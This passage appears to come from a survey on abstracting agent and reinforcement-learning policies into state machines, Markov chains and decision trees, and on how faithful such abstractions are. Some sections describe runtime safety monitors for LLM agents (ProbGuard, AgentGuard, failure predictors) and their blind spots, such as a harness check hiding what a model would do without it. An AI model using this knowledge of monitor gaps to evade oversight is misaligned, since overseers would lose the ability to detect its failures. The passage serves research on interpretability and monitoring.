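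Merging the tree's nodes by last activity always leaves one state per activity plus the start state, because exactly one activity leads into each node except the start. The number of states therefore depends only on the vocabulary of activities. Splitting "tool result" into "result" and "error" would add a state, but changing the order of the agent's steps would not add or remove one, so a small machine is not evidence that the agent behaves simply.

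The machine also records only the last activity. In the example, "customer message" leads to both "look up booking" and "cancel booking", so the machine allows a cancellation right after the customer's first message, although this agent always asks for confirmation first. This is the same fault as the false path through the delivery robot's corridor. A reviewer could not use this machine to check whether the agent asks before it cancels. The paper acknowledges that its construction is classical. Analysts of business processes have long drawn the same graph of which activity directly follows which.

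### What the small machines predict

The paper applied the method to twelve public datasets with between 184 and 8,337 runs each. The smallest machine, for navigation in phone apps, has 7 states, and the largest, for telecom support, has 43. Replay fitness, the share of steps in recorded runs that the machine can reproduce, was at least 0.997 on runs not used to build the machines.

High replay fitness is easy to achieve. EDSM's one-state machine scores a perfect 1.000 because it permits any sequence of activities. Machines with only two to four activities, which record little more than who wrote each message, score at least 0.999.

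The paper's machines do exclude some behaviour. They rejected every random sequence of activities and at least 99.9% of real runs with their steps shuffled. However, shuffled runs are easy to reject, because each contains many neighbouring pairs of steps and one unfamiliar pair is enough for rejection. Smaller changes are harder to detect. The machine accepted 39% of telecom runs with a single step deleted.

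Predicting the next activity is a more demanding test. Knowing only how common each activity is leaves an average uncertainty of 2.44 bits across five datasets, equivalent to a choice between five or six equally likely activities. Knowing the machine's current state reduces this to 0.93 bits, or about two activities. The current state is just the last activity, so a table of which activity follows which should do equally well, and the paper found that the two agree to within 0.0009 bits. The best model that also used earlier activities reached 0.73 bits, so those activities also help predict the next one.

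The paper also gave the machine's probabilities to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to predict an agent's next activity. This worked better on all eight datasets than Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that supplies typical sequences from successful runs. In retail support, the dataset used to choose the prompt format, accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 52.9% for Agent Workflow Memory. Accuracy was only 52.2% when the prompt listed the whole machine, so the gain came from giving the model a short list of likely next steps.

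The paper evaluates failure prediction with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and replay fitness does no better. The paper therefore measured how often a run visited each state, how long its messages in that state were, how many errors occurred and how improbable its transitions were. A classifier trained on these features scored from 0.703 on a synthetic coding dataset to 0.941 on telecom support.

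Much of this signal is available without the state machine. In a separate comparison on telecom support, a small neural network scored 0.962 using only activity counts, run length and a measure of variety, and 0.969 using the state machine's per-state features. The difference was larger in retail support, where the per-state features raised the score from 0.747 to 0.800.

The paper also tested an early warning that flags repetitive SWE-agent runs about a third of the way through. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.904. However, 84% of the SWE-agent runs fail, so flagging every run would score 0.914.

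The machine is more useful for describing how the coding agent fails. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states about 55 times on average, compared with 25 for successful ones. About 44% of the failures were long runs stuck in a cycle of edits, while most of the others submitted an unsuccessful fix early.

### One machine for four models

Three of the datasets come from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and contain runs of the same tasks by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each dataset, a single machine built from all four models' runs replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. The paper presents this as evidence that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the language model does.

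A machine this coarse could hardly have shown a difference between the models. If one model always looked up the booking first and another always asked a question first, the pooled machine would contain both transitions and replay both models' runs perfectly. The states would also match, because most of them are names of tools and the harness gives every model the same tools. The harness also determines many transitions, since a tool result follows a tool call whichever model made it.

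Replaying one model's runs on a state machine built from another model's runs is more informative. The paper did this too, and also tested whether a failure predictor trained on one model works for the others.

| Task | Replay fitness, same model | Replay fitness, other models | Failure AUROC, same model | Failure AUROC, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.773 |
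| Retail | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.905 |

The replay figures support the weaker claim that the four models mostly use the same transitions. But on the same datasets, machines built from successful runs and from failed runs also had identical structures. If the structure is the same for success and failure, its similarity across models is weak evidence that the models behave alike. The models may differ in how often they take each transition, and the lower AUROC on other models suggests that some failures are model-specific.

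The experiment also did not vary the harness. Comparing the influence of the harness with that of the model would require running the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses, to see whether behaviour changed more than it does between models. The paper replayed runs from one dataset on machines from another and found a fitness of at most 0.51, but the tasks and activity names changed along with the harness. All four models date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

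### A vocabulary written by a language model

The activity rules in *Automata from Agent Traces* need a person who knows each dataset. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, give this job to a language model. They recorded 20 runs, of up to 20 steps each, for each of 12 security-testing tasks. The language model then names the steps in three stages:

1. It reads the runs of a task and proposes categories for actions and observations. An observation category states how useful the result was and what it concerned.
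2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and gives every step one action category and one observation category from the final list.

For an agent that repairs programs, for example, ATLAS might relabel a long test command as "run tests" and the page of output that follows as "discovery: failing test". It also marks the end of each run as a success or failure. The Alergia algorithm then learns a Markov chain in which each state is labelled with an action and an observation.

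Alergia merges histories with similar recorded futures, so several states can have the same label. This could fix the fault in the airline example. The customer's first message and the later confirmation are the same activity, but different steps follow them, so Alergia can put them in separate states if the logs contain enough runs.

Twenty runs may be too few for this. With the delivery robot's setting of α = 0.05, two nodes that all 20 runs pass through count as different only if the shares being compared differ by more than about 61 percentage points. The transition probabilities are also rough. One of the chains has 57 states, and 20 runs of at most 20 steps give an average of at most about seven steps per state. If 6 of 20 runs take a branch, the chain gives it a probability of 30%, but the data are consistent with anything from about 12% to 54%.

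The chains show patterns that are hard to see in the logs. The agent usually explores first, then takes different steps depending on what it finds. Some paths loop, and some lead repeatedly to the same kind of failure, such as a malformed command. In one task, the agent went on exploring in 70% of cases even though it had already found what it needed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they do not know exactly why.

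One method made the 57-state chain readable by keeping only the shortest paths to success and removing the loops, which left seven states. A second method reduced a 41-state chain to seven by keeping the most probable transitions and collapsing each group of states that can all reach one another. Both methods remove states that cannot lead to success, so the simplified chains show how the agent succeeds but little about how it fails. The second method can also hide important steps. In the paper's example, one collapsed group contained a step that mattered for success.

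The vocabulary is another source of uncertainty. The same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, acted as the agent and named the categories, so it may miss the same distinctions when describing its actions as when choosing them. Another model might divide the same runs differently and produce a different chain.

Some evidence suggests that the chains contain useful information. A smaller model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs when it received one suggestion at a time from them, compared with 1 of 60 without help. ATLAS also stores common commands for each action category, which may explain part of this gain. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have not yet tested whether the chains help people understand an agent.

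### Other ways to define a state

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) has developers list the states and actions in a configuration file. The example is RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent whose software already moves it through stages such as "understand the bug" and "collect information". AgentGuard uses these stages as its states. It counts transitions while the agent works and continually updates a Markov decision process, from which it calculates, for instance, the expected number of steps to completion. A very high number suggests that the agent is in a loop. Koohestani names the hand-made states as a limitation, and *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives states from logs instead.

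*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) begins with a safety rule, for example that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts turn the rule into predicates such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of predicate values is a state. ProbGuard builds a Markov chain by counting the transitions between these states. It adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, even if it never occurred. If a state has 184 recorded exits and four possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. By contrast, *Automata from Agent Traces* deletes transitions that occurred only once.

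While the agent runs, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household agent driven by GPT-4o-mini. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. They also report that ProbGuard warned of traffic violations many seconds in advance, but the driving system it monitored does not use a language model.

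*Automata from Agent Traces* reports an average AUROC of 0.817 for its failure predictor and 0.641 for its own implementation of ProbGuard. The datasets had no expert predicates, so this implementation used the activity as its state. The comparison therefore leaves out the part of ProbGuard that contains the safety knowledge.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, present TraceToChain, which groups steps automatically. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm then puts similar steps into the same state, and the chain has two further states for final success and failure. This allows one to calculate the probability of success within a given number of steps. In the simplest case, the agent has one working state, from which it succeeds with probability μ and fails with probability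 ε at each step. Then

P(success within d steps) = μ ÷ (μ + ε) × (1 − (1 − μ − ε)ᵈ)

If μ is 10% and ε is 5%, the agent has a 54% chance of success within ten steps and a 67% chance with no step limit.

TraceToChain also tests the Markov assumption, which the last-activity machine relies on without testing. The first check is whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions enough to justify a more complex model. The second compares the predicted times to success with the recorded ones. If either check fails, TraceToChain rejects the chain. Tran-Truong and Le tried this on 15 simulated datasets in which the next step depended on the last two. Only the first check detected this, and it did so in all 15.

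In SWE-agent's logs, the next activity seems to depend on more than the last one. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports that uncertainty about the next activity falls from 1.06 bits given the last activity to 0.80 bits given the last two. However, Tran-Truong and Le have validated TraceToChain only on synthetic runs, not on the raw logs of real agents.

| Method | What a state is | Where the vocabulary comes from |
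|---|---|---|
| Last-activity merging | The most recent activity | Extraction rules for each dataset |
| ATLAS | Histories with the same label and similar futures | A language model |
| AgentGuard | A stage of the task | The developer's configuration file |
| ProbGuard | A combination of true and false predicates | Experts, based on a safety rule |
| TraceToChain | A cluster of similar steps | A clustering algorithm, using chosen features |

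### The agent together with its surroundings

These machines all describe the agent together with its tools and environment, rather than the language model alone, because that is what the traces record. ATLAS labels each state with the agent's action and the result, and ProbGuard's predicates describe the stove as well as the robot. If the airline's database starts to time out, the transition probabilities will change even though the model is the same.

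AgentGuard's Markov decision process separates the agent's choices from their outcomes, as a policy graph does. But Koohestani estimates the chance of success from the highest probability that any sequence of choices could achieve. An ideal decision-maker could reach that probability with these tools, but the actual agent may do worse.

A description of the whole system may be enough for preventing accidents, since an unattended stove is dangerous whatever the cause. It is less suitable for judging the model. If the airline's harness required confirmation before every cancellation, the traces would not show that the model would otherwise cancel without it. Moving the model to a harness without that check could reveal behaviour missing from the state machine.

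## Where do the predicates come from, and what can they fail to say?

Every abstraction describes states using some set of predicates. If those predicates can't distinguish two states, the abstraction can't either, no matter how many runs were used to build it.

### Stops that look like noise

Suppose the delivery robot's designer leaves out the predicate "a person is nearby" and keeps only "carrying a parcel" and "battery low". To keep the arithmetic simple, this robot stops exactly when a person is nearby, without the extra waiting step. In 10,000 recorded steps with a parcel and a good battery, it drives forward on 9,700 and stops on 300. The node shows "forward 97%, stop 3%", and the stops look like noise. The missing predicate splits the node into two deterministic ones:

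| Node | Steps | Forward | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying, battery fine | 10,000 | 97% | 3% |
| Carrying, battery fine, nobody nearby | 9,700 | 100% | 0% |
| Carrying, battery fine, person nearby | 300 | 0% | 100% |

Recording a million steps instead of 10,000 would not have revealed this. It would only have narrowed the margin of error on the 3% from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.03. The figure is an average over the concrete states in the node,

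P(a | node) = Σ P(s | node) × π(a | s), where the sum runs over the states s in the node

and many policies have the same average. A robot that stops at random on 3% of its steps produces the same node. So does a robot that never stops for people but occasionally stops in empty corridors. No amount of data in this vocabulary can tell the three robots apart.

The raw recordings may still contain the difference. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore advise storing everything observed before converting it into predicates, in case the designer wants to change the vocabulary later. The timing of the stops can also suggest that a predicate is missing, though not which one. If people usually stay nearby for several steps, the stops come in clusters, whereas random stops would not.

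### Five sources of vocabulary

Predicates can also come from sources other than a designer. The sources differ in who can read the result and who can confirm that a predicate's name matches its meaning.

| Source | Example | Who can read it | Who checks the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert | "a person is nearby" | Anyone who knows the task | Whoever compares the code's output with real cases |
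| Thresholds on measurements | "charge ≤ 17.3%" | Anyone who knows the units | The test is exact, but a label such as "low" needs human judgement |
| Objects detected in images | "the ball is above the paddle" | Anyone who can see the screen | Whoever has a record of the true positions |
| Codes learned by a network | (+1, 0, −1, 0) | Nobody, without further work | A person who studies the situations behind each code |
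| A language model | "the door is open" | Anyone | Often the same language model |

An expert's predicate is easy to read, but someone has to code it, and the code can only use what the recordings contain. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven features to describe a self-driving car, including "PedestrianNearby" and "TrafficLightNearby". The public dataset it uses, nuScenes, does not give the colour of the lights, so when the car passes a light without braking, the graph cannot show whether the light was green or the car broke the law. Montese and colleagues think a green light is more likely.

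They also found a predicate that was wrong. In one scene, the dataset's map lacked part of a lane divider, so the code misjudged the car's position in its lane and the graph registered a lane change too late. They found the error by comparing the graph's output with what had happened in the scene, a slow check that covers one scene at a time.

Formal verification can also depend on people. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises a method by Vinzent and colleagues because users have to supply its predicates, which adds considerable work.

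A decision tree produces predicates automatically, because each test it learns is a yes-or-no statement about a measurement. The names people give these predicates can mislead readers. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of "sugar high" and "sugar low", separated by an arbitrary threshold that a tree learned. A doctor who read "sugar high" would probably assume the threshold was a medical limit.

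If the agent acts on images, another network can first detect the objects in them. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) trained such a detector for Atari games without labelled examples. They then trained a policy network on the detected objects and the relations between them, and converted the policy into if-then rules. The detector labelled many trees in Skiing as the player and often missed the ball in Pong.

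These errors lowered scores much more in Boxing than in Pong. The best rules for Boxing scored 91.2 points with the true positions of the objects and 51.8 with the detected ones. Much of the loss came before the conversion into rules, since the corresponding networks scored 93.0 and 65.0. In Pong, the best rules scored 15.0 with true positions and 14.4 with detected ones, so missing the ball some of the time hardly mattered. Each figure is an average of only five games. Grandien and colleagues could measure the detector's errors because software can read the true positions out of an Atari game, but no such record exists for an office corridor.

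The memory codes that Koul and colleagues extracted need no detector or expert, but their meaning is hard to work out, as *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) points out. A language model readily supplies clear names, as in ATLAS, but a clear name is no evidence that the model applies it correctly.

### Predicates about a partner

The cooking game Overcooked allows a direct test of which predicates an abstraction needs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built four graphs for each agent, each with a different vocabulary, then let each graph control the agent's character in place of the original policy. The basic vocabulary covers what the agent is holding, the state of the pots, and which move leads towards the nearest onion, dish, pot or serving area. The other three add what the partner is holding, the partner's direction, or both.

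The most informative kitchen has a counter down the middle. The agent on the left can reach the onions and dishes and has to pass them to the agent on the right, who cooks and serves. In the table, a cooking agent that had learned to work with a model of a human player scored 108 points, while one that had learned alongside a second network scored 395.

| Vocabulary | Change in score, agent trained with a human model | Its action entropy (bits) | Change in score, agent trained with a network |
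|---|---|---|---|
| Own situation | −108.0 | 1.70 | −19.8 |
| Plus what the partner holds | −108.0 | 1.57 | −15.8 |
| Plus where the partner is | +0.6 | 1.65 | −11.9 |
| Plus both | +8.6 | 1.49 | −19.8 |

The first agent's graph matched the original when its predicates included the partner's position, but lost the entire score without it. (The signs in the paper's results are the reverse of those in its formula, but a loss of exactly the original's score makes sense only if the graph scored nothing.) The second agent's graph, in the same kitchen, lost at most 5% of the score with any of the vocabularies. Two policies for the same task can therefore depend on different predicates, so a designer cannot tell from the task alone which ones a policy requires.

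Action entropy is as misleading here as in the traffic-light example. Lower entropy is supposed to indicate a better vocabulary, but the graph using "what the partner holds" (1.57 bits) scored nothing, while the graph using "where the partner is" (1.65 bits) did as well as the original agent.

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* reports a similar pattern for an earlier set of agents. In most of its five kitchens, the graphs worked without any predicates about the partner, but in the kitchen with the dividing counter, they did well only when the predicates included the partner's position. Both experiments compare scores rather than individual actions.

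### Two ways for a vocabulary to fall short

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured fidelity directly. They trained simulated drones to find three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Each drone sends its neighbours one of 128 possible messages at every step, and nobody assigns the messages a meaning in advance. For teams of five, they distilled each drone's network into a tree of depth 15 and widened the vocabulary in stages:

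| Features available to the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 14 raw observations, such as position and speed | 78.2% |
| Plus spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target | 89.4% |
| Plus communication features, such as the messages received | 94.7% |
| Plus task features, such as which targets the team has captured | 97.9% |

Better features raised fidelity far more than a bigger tree did. With the full vocabulary, increasing the depth from 15 to 20 grew the tree from about 3,600 nodes to 8,400 but raised fidelity by only 0.4 percentage points.

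The gain of 19.7 points comes partly from giving the tree information it lacked and partly from restating information it already had in a more convenient form. Each drone's network uses messages from neighbouring drones, but the 14 raw observations do not include them, so a tree limited to those observations lacks part of the network's input, however large it is. A tree can approximate other features, such as "within three cells of the edge", from raw coordinates, but needs several tests to do it, so a larger tree may make up for not having them. The hand-made feature that Al-Tamari and Kadour supplied for balancing a pole was of this second kind. The published figures don't separate the two effects, and the gain at each step also depends on the order in which Farooq and Iqbal added the features.

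Some of the features may even give the tree information that the drone lacks. A drone senses targets only within two cells, but the trees' most common test uses the distance to the nearest target, which Farooq and Iqbal compute from the true positions. The network could get this information only indirectly, through its memory or its neighbours' messages. A tree that tests this distance may therefore predict the drone's moves well but misdescribe what the drone is reacting to.

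The same study shows that a property's name can suggest more than its definition requires. One property Farooq and Iqbal checked, "role differentiation", sounds like a division of labour, but it requires only that the drone farthest from a target be more than twice as far away as the nearest one. Drones moving at random would often satisfy it. The trees met this condition with a probability of 68.8%, short of the required 75%, and Farooq and Iqbal attribute the shortfall partly to a lack of features that identify each drone's role. They do not report the networks' own figure for this property, so the networks may not divide the work, in which case the missing features are not the cause.

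### Why not include every predicate?

If extra predicates help, one could include every predicate anyone can think of. But k yes-or-no predicates allow 2ᵏ abstract states, and the recordings have to cover all the states that occur. With 10,000 recorded steps for the delivery robot:

| Predicates | Possible nodes | Average steps per node |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 0.01 |

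A longer vocabulary of predicates can express more distinctions, but the nodes then contain too little data to support them. In a node with ten recorded steps, an action that the robot takes 3% of the time has a 74% chance of not appearing.

Montese and colleagues' eleven features allow 122,880 combinations, but their 830 driving scenes contain only about 33,000 frames. Many combinations are impossible or rare, so the actual graph is much smaller. The rare combinations still have little data, though, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the critical states people want explained are often among the less frequent ones. They also found that, for the agent that needed to know its partner's position, adding both partner predicates reduced the uncertainty about its action from 1.70 to 1.49 bits. However, it raised the uncertainty about the next state from 0.48 to 0.91 bits, because the graph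 now had to predict the partner's movements too.

A decision tree avoids part of this growth by testing a predicate only where it is useful, but it may repeat the same series of tests in several branches. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) removes this repetition by collecting the tests from a learned tree, putting them in a fixed order and merging identical sub-branches. The fixed order can create impossible paths, such as one that requires the temperature to be both at most 19 and above 20, and the method deletes these. In half of the benchmark cases, the diagram was no larger than the tree. Merging can make the representation more compact, but someone still has to choose the predicates.

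### Selecting predicates by their consequences

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate that decision. They start from the idea that a predicate is worth keeping if, without it, the agent would confuse states that require different actions. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), measures how different two states are by the largest gap between their Q-values for the same action:

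D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

In an empty corridor, the delivery robot's Q was 8 for driving on and 7.2 for waiting. With a person in front of the wheels, Q was −40 for driving on and 6 for waiting. The two situations differ by 48 for driving on and 1.2 for waiting, so D, the larger difference, is 48. Two stretches of empty corridor with differently coloured walls might have a D of almost zero.

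DRS takes a fixed list of candidate predicates and a limit on how many to keep. It looks at pairs of recorded states and chooses the predicates that minimize the total D of the pairs they fail to separate. In the experiments, the chosen predicates also had to separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the agent takes different actions. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but grouping states with identical predicate values keeps the calculation manageable.

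Raman and colleagues tested DRS on five tasks, including Pong, pole balancing and a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. DRS kept a quarter of the candidate predicates in each task, and the researchers then trained a new policy to act on these alone. When the predicates' values were always correct, DRS gave the best results in four of the five tasks, beating the best of three simpler selection rules by between 5% (in Boxing) and 159% (in pole balancing), but it did poorly in Pong.

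The theory behind DRS is less reassuring than the experiments. It caps the loss in value at 2ε ÷ (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest D between two states that the vocabulary merges. With γ = 0.9, this is 200 times ε. If the delivery robot's vocabulary merged states that differed by one point, the bound would allow a loss of 200 points, while a delivery earns 10. Raman and colleagues also prove that DRS finds the selection with the smallest ε, but they dropped one of the proof's constraints in the experiments because it was too restrictive.

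DRS also chose the same 112 of 312 descriptive features that researchers had earlier picked by hand for a dataset of bird photographs. A much simpler rule, which prefers features whose values vary most, chose them too, so the match is weak evidence for DRS in particular. Identifying a bird also involves no sequence of decisions, unlike the tasks that policies are trained for.

Even a well-chosen predicate is of little use if its detector is unreliable. In pole balancing, three predicates that were 95% accurate gave a score of 77 out of 100, but at 85% accuracy the score never rose above 43. Raman and colleagues' formula helps explain the difference. If two states differ in one predicate and the detector's errors are independent, the detector gives them different values with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is its accuracy. This probability is about 90% when the detector is 95% accurate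 and 75% when it is 85% accurate.

Errors that are not independent can do much more damage. Raman and colleagues prove that even near-perfect detectors can leave the two most different states indistinguishable if the errors fall in the wrong places. In the example at the start of this section, a broken detector that always reported "nobody nearby" would be 97% accurate, but the graph would be no better than one without the predicate.

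DRS also depends on the Q-values it starts from. If the robot's network never learned that hitting people is bad, its Q-values would be much the same with or without a person in front of the robot. D would then be close to zero, and DRS might discard "a person is nearby", the one predicate that could show a reviewer the network's mistake. A guarantee that DRS tolerates small errors in Q does not cover an error this large.

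### Inventing predicates that nobody listed

DRS can only choose from the list it receives. Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, start with an empty list. Their system is for a robot with ready-made skills, such as picking up or stacking objects, and it learns when each skill works so that a planner can combine them. It invents predicates in four steps:

1. The robot tries out sequences of skills and records camera images before and after each attempt, along with whether the attempt succeeded.
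2. The system looks for a success and a failure of the same skill that its current vocabulary cannot tell apart.
3. It shows the pair to a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, here one that accepts images), which proposes a predicate to distinguish them.
4. The foundation model judges whether the predicate is true in the other recorded images, and the system keeps the predicate if it helps to explain enough of the recorded attempts.

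If a delivery robot enters the lift once and bumps into it the next time, the model might propose the predicate "the lift door is open". We could apply the same idea to the node at the start of this section by comparing a step on which the robot drove forward with one on which it stopped. Yang and colleagues report that their system let robots solve new tasks with many steps, in simulation and in the real world.

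Step 4 checks predicates against the recorded successes and failures, and one that doesn't fit is unlikely to survive. This tests whether a predicate is useful, but a useful predicate can still have a misleading name. If the foundation model judged "the lift door is open" by whether the lift's light was on, the predicate might still fit every recording. The system also discards small groups of unusual outcomes as noise, which protects it from the model's errors but could remove a real but rare effect.

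The second step matters most for policy abstraction because it detects that the vocabulary is insufficient. *Bridging the Gap* (2020), which builds explanations from user-specified concepts, also includes a way to recognise when those concepts are insufficient. Detection can fail when an existing predicate can stand in for the missing one. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) warns that a system may settle on a wrong hypothesis in its existing concepts instead of recognising that it needs a new one. For example, if most people walk about near the canteen and the vocabulary includes "near the canteen" but not "a person is nearby", the resulting description would be that the robot tends to stop near the canteen. That description would fit the recordings but would no longer hold once the canteen closed.

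### The designer's guess about what could go wrong

A vocabulary chosen for a task reflects someone's guess about what matters in it. Grandien and colleagues considered the score and timer in Boxing irrelevant to playing the game, so their detector ignores them. They may well be right, but if a policy changed its tactics in the last ten seconds, its rules could not show the change.

Montese and colleagues' guess about what their car might be trying to do left out avoiding a collision. They gave the graph a list of possible purposes, such as keeping to its lane or letting pedestrians cross, and chose the features to match. In one scene, another vehicle cut in without signalling and the car braked. The explanation generated from the graph was that the car would brake in order to change lanes to the left, because braking had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Such small numbers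 make the explanation worthless, but a reader who saw it without them could take it seriously. Montese and colleagues recognise the gap and propose adding purposes such as obstacle avoidance.

"PedestrianNearby" was also too coarse. In 16.4% of the cases where the graph predicted that the car would let a pedestrian cross, the car neither braked nor stopped. The paper gives the same percentage for stop signs and traffic lights, so the number may be a copying error, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figure. The pedestrian might have been in another lane, or a police officer waving the car on. The feature can only be "yes" or "no", so the graph cannot separate these harmless cases from dangerous ones. Montese and colleagues suggest adding more values.

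Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat such repairs as a normal part of the method. They argue that experts are likely to guess the right predicates sooner, but non-experts can find them with more rounds of revision.

Revision works when a missing distinction leaves a visible trace, like the unexplained 3% of stops, but some missing distinctions leave none. Suppose the code for "a person is nearby" recognises only people who are standing, and the robot's network has the same weakness. When someone in a wheelchair is in the way, the predicate is false and the robot drives on. That step goes into the "nobody nearby, forward 100%" node, which still looks deterministic.

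## How faithful are these abstractions, and what does simplicity cost?

No single score can show how good an abstraction is, so researchers use several, which often give conflicting results. For example, if a decision tree for the robot that overlooks wheelchairs were built with the same faulty predicate, it would keep driving exactly when the network does. The tree would have 100% fidelity to the network but would still be a dangerous controller.

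### Five measures

| Measure | What it calculates | States or runs in the average | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Share of states in which both models choose the same action | Usually states from the network's own runs | Whether the disagreements are costly |
| Agreement on the abstraction's own states | The same share | States the abstraction reaches when it acts | Whether it matches the network on the network's usual path |
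| Return | Total reward when the abstraction acts in place of the network | The abstraction's runs, from the task's starting states | Whether it behaves like the network |
| Multi-step prediction | Share of correct predictions of the action several steps ahead | Starting points from the network's runs | Whether it is right about uncommon turns of events |
| Replay fitness | Share of recorded steps that the machine can reproduce | Recorded runs | Whether it also permits things the agent never does |

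The first two rows use the same formula with different test states:

agreement = Σ d(s) × m(s)

Here d(s) is the share of test states that are s, and m(s) is 1 if both models choose the same action in s and 0 otherwise. Suppose the delivery robot's tree agrees with the network on 99% of states in the middle of a corridor and 50% of states along the wall. The network always stays in the middle, so the tree agrees with it on 99% of the states the network visits. If steering errors put the tree along the wall for 40% of its own steps, it agrees with the network on 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 79%, of the states the tree visits.

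A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the test states. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of an interpretability task, which must specify the distribution of questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation that count, and the measure of error. Farooq and Iqbal reported 97.9% fidelity for their drones' trees, measured on 20,000 recorded state–action pairs kept out of training. That figure does not cover states the drones would reach only through a tree's mistakes.

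An abstraction meant to explain the network should be tested on the states the network visits, while one meant to replace it should be tested on the states it reaches when it runs on its own. This choice doesn't arise under a stricter standard described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), where "faithful surrogates" must give the same output as the original for every input in a chosen domain.

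Multi-step prediction is harder than fidelity because errors accumulate and because it requires a model of how the environment responds. If a model predicts each action correctly with 90% probability and its errors are independent, it gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time. Replay fitness is much easier to achieve, as EDSM's one-state machine for agent logs showed.

Several of these scores are also easy to inflate when one action dominates. If a robot drives forward on 97% of its steps, the rule "always forward" has a fidelity of 97%, and it predicts the action fifty steps ahead just as well. In an extreme case, two of Qian and colleagues' Atari networks had learned to take the same action at every step, so any abstraction could match them trivially. Reporting the score of the best constant rule next to the fidelity would expose such cases.

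### When fidelity and return disagree

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, measured both faithfulness and what is lost through simplicity on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. They first compress the screen into 16 numbers. For each recorded state, they calculate Shapley values, which divide the credit for the network's choice among the 16 numbers. They then sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions and find a state on the border between each pair of clusters. They query the network for its action in each border state and fit a simple model to the answers. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, and Road Runner has 18 actions and 153 pairs, so each model is fitted to very few examples.

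In Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and Zhao fitted a logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the inputs into a probability for each action. It agreed with the network on 82.9% of states but played poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its network on only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the network. Both agreement figures are averages over 100 episodes, though Qian and Zhao do not say in their main text which policy chose the actions.

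The Ms. Pac-Man result is easier to explain. At 82.9% fidelity, the model chooses a different action from the network about 86 times in 500 steps, and one wrong turn beside a ghost can lose a life. In Bastani and colleagues' corridor, a student with 90% fidelity earned nothing because of a single error.

The Road Runner tree can play well without matching the network. Some of the 18 controls may have the same effect at a given moment, so the tree loses nothing by choosing a different one. The network also makes mistakes, and the tree gains when it doesn't copy them. But the tree incorrectly predicts the network's next action on 45.3% of steps, so the network may play quite differently from what the tree's rules describe.

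The tree's advantage disappeared in the follow-up, when Qian and colleagues fitted the models to all the states the network visited instead of the border states. The Road Runner tree then earned 98.9% of the network's return. Higher fidelity still did not guarantee a higher return. In a moon-landing task, a tree agreed with the network on 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed on 73.0% and earned 198.4%. The network was weak, so a model could earn more by acting differently.

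Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That order is right for choosing a controller, but fidelity should come first when the goal is to explain the network, since the logistic regression that doubled the network's return clearly behaves differently from it.

A similar problem arises with continuous actions. Two models almost never choose exactly the same force, so researchers measure the average squared difference between their actions instead. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of simple model on nine control tasks and found that a smaller average difference did not always bring a higher return, because small deviations can compound over a run. A high return can also hide differences. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree succeeded every time, but it used jerky forces that the network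 never used.

### What a smaller tree costs

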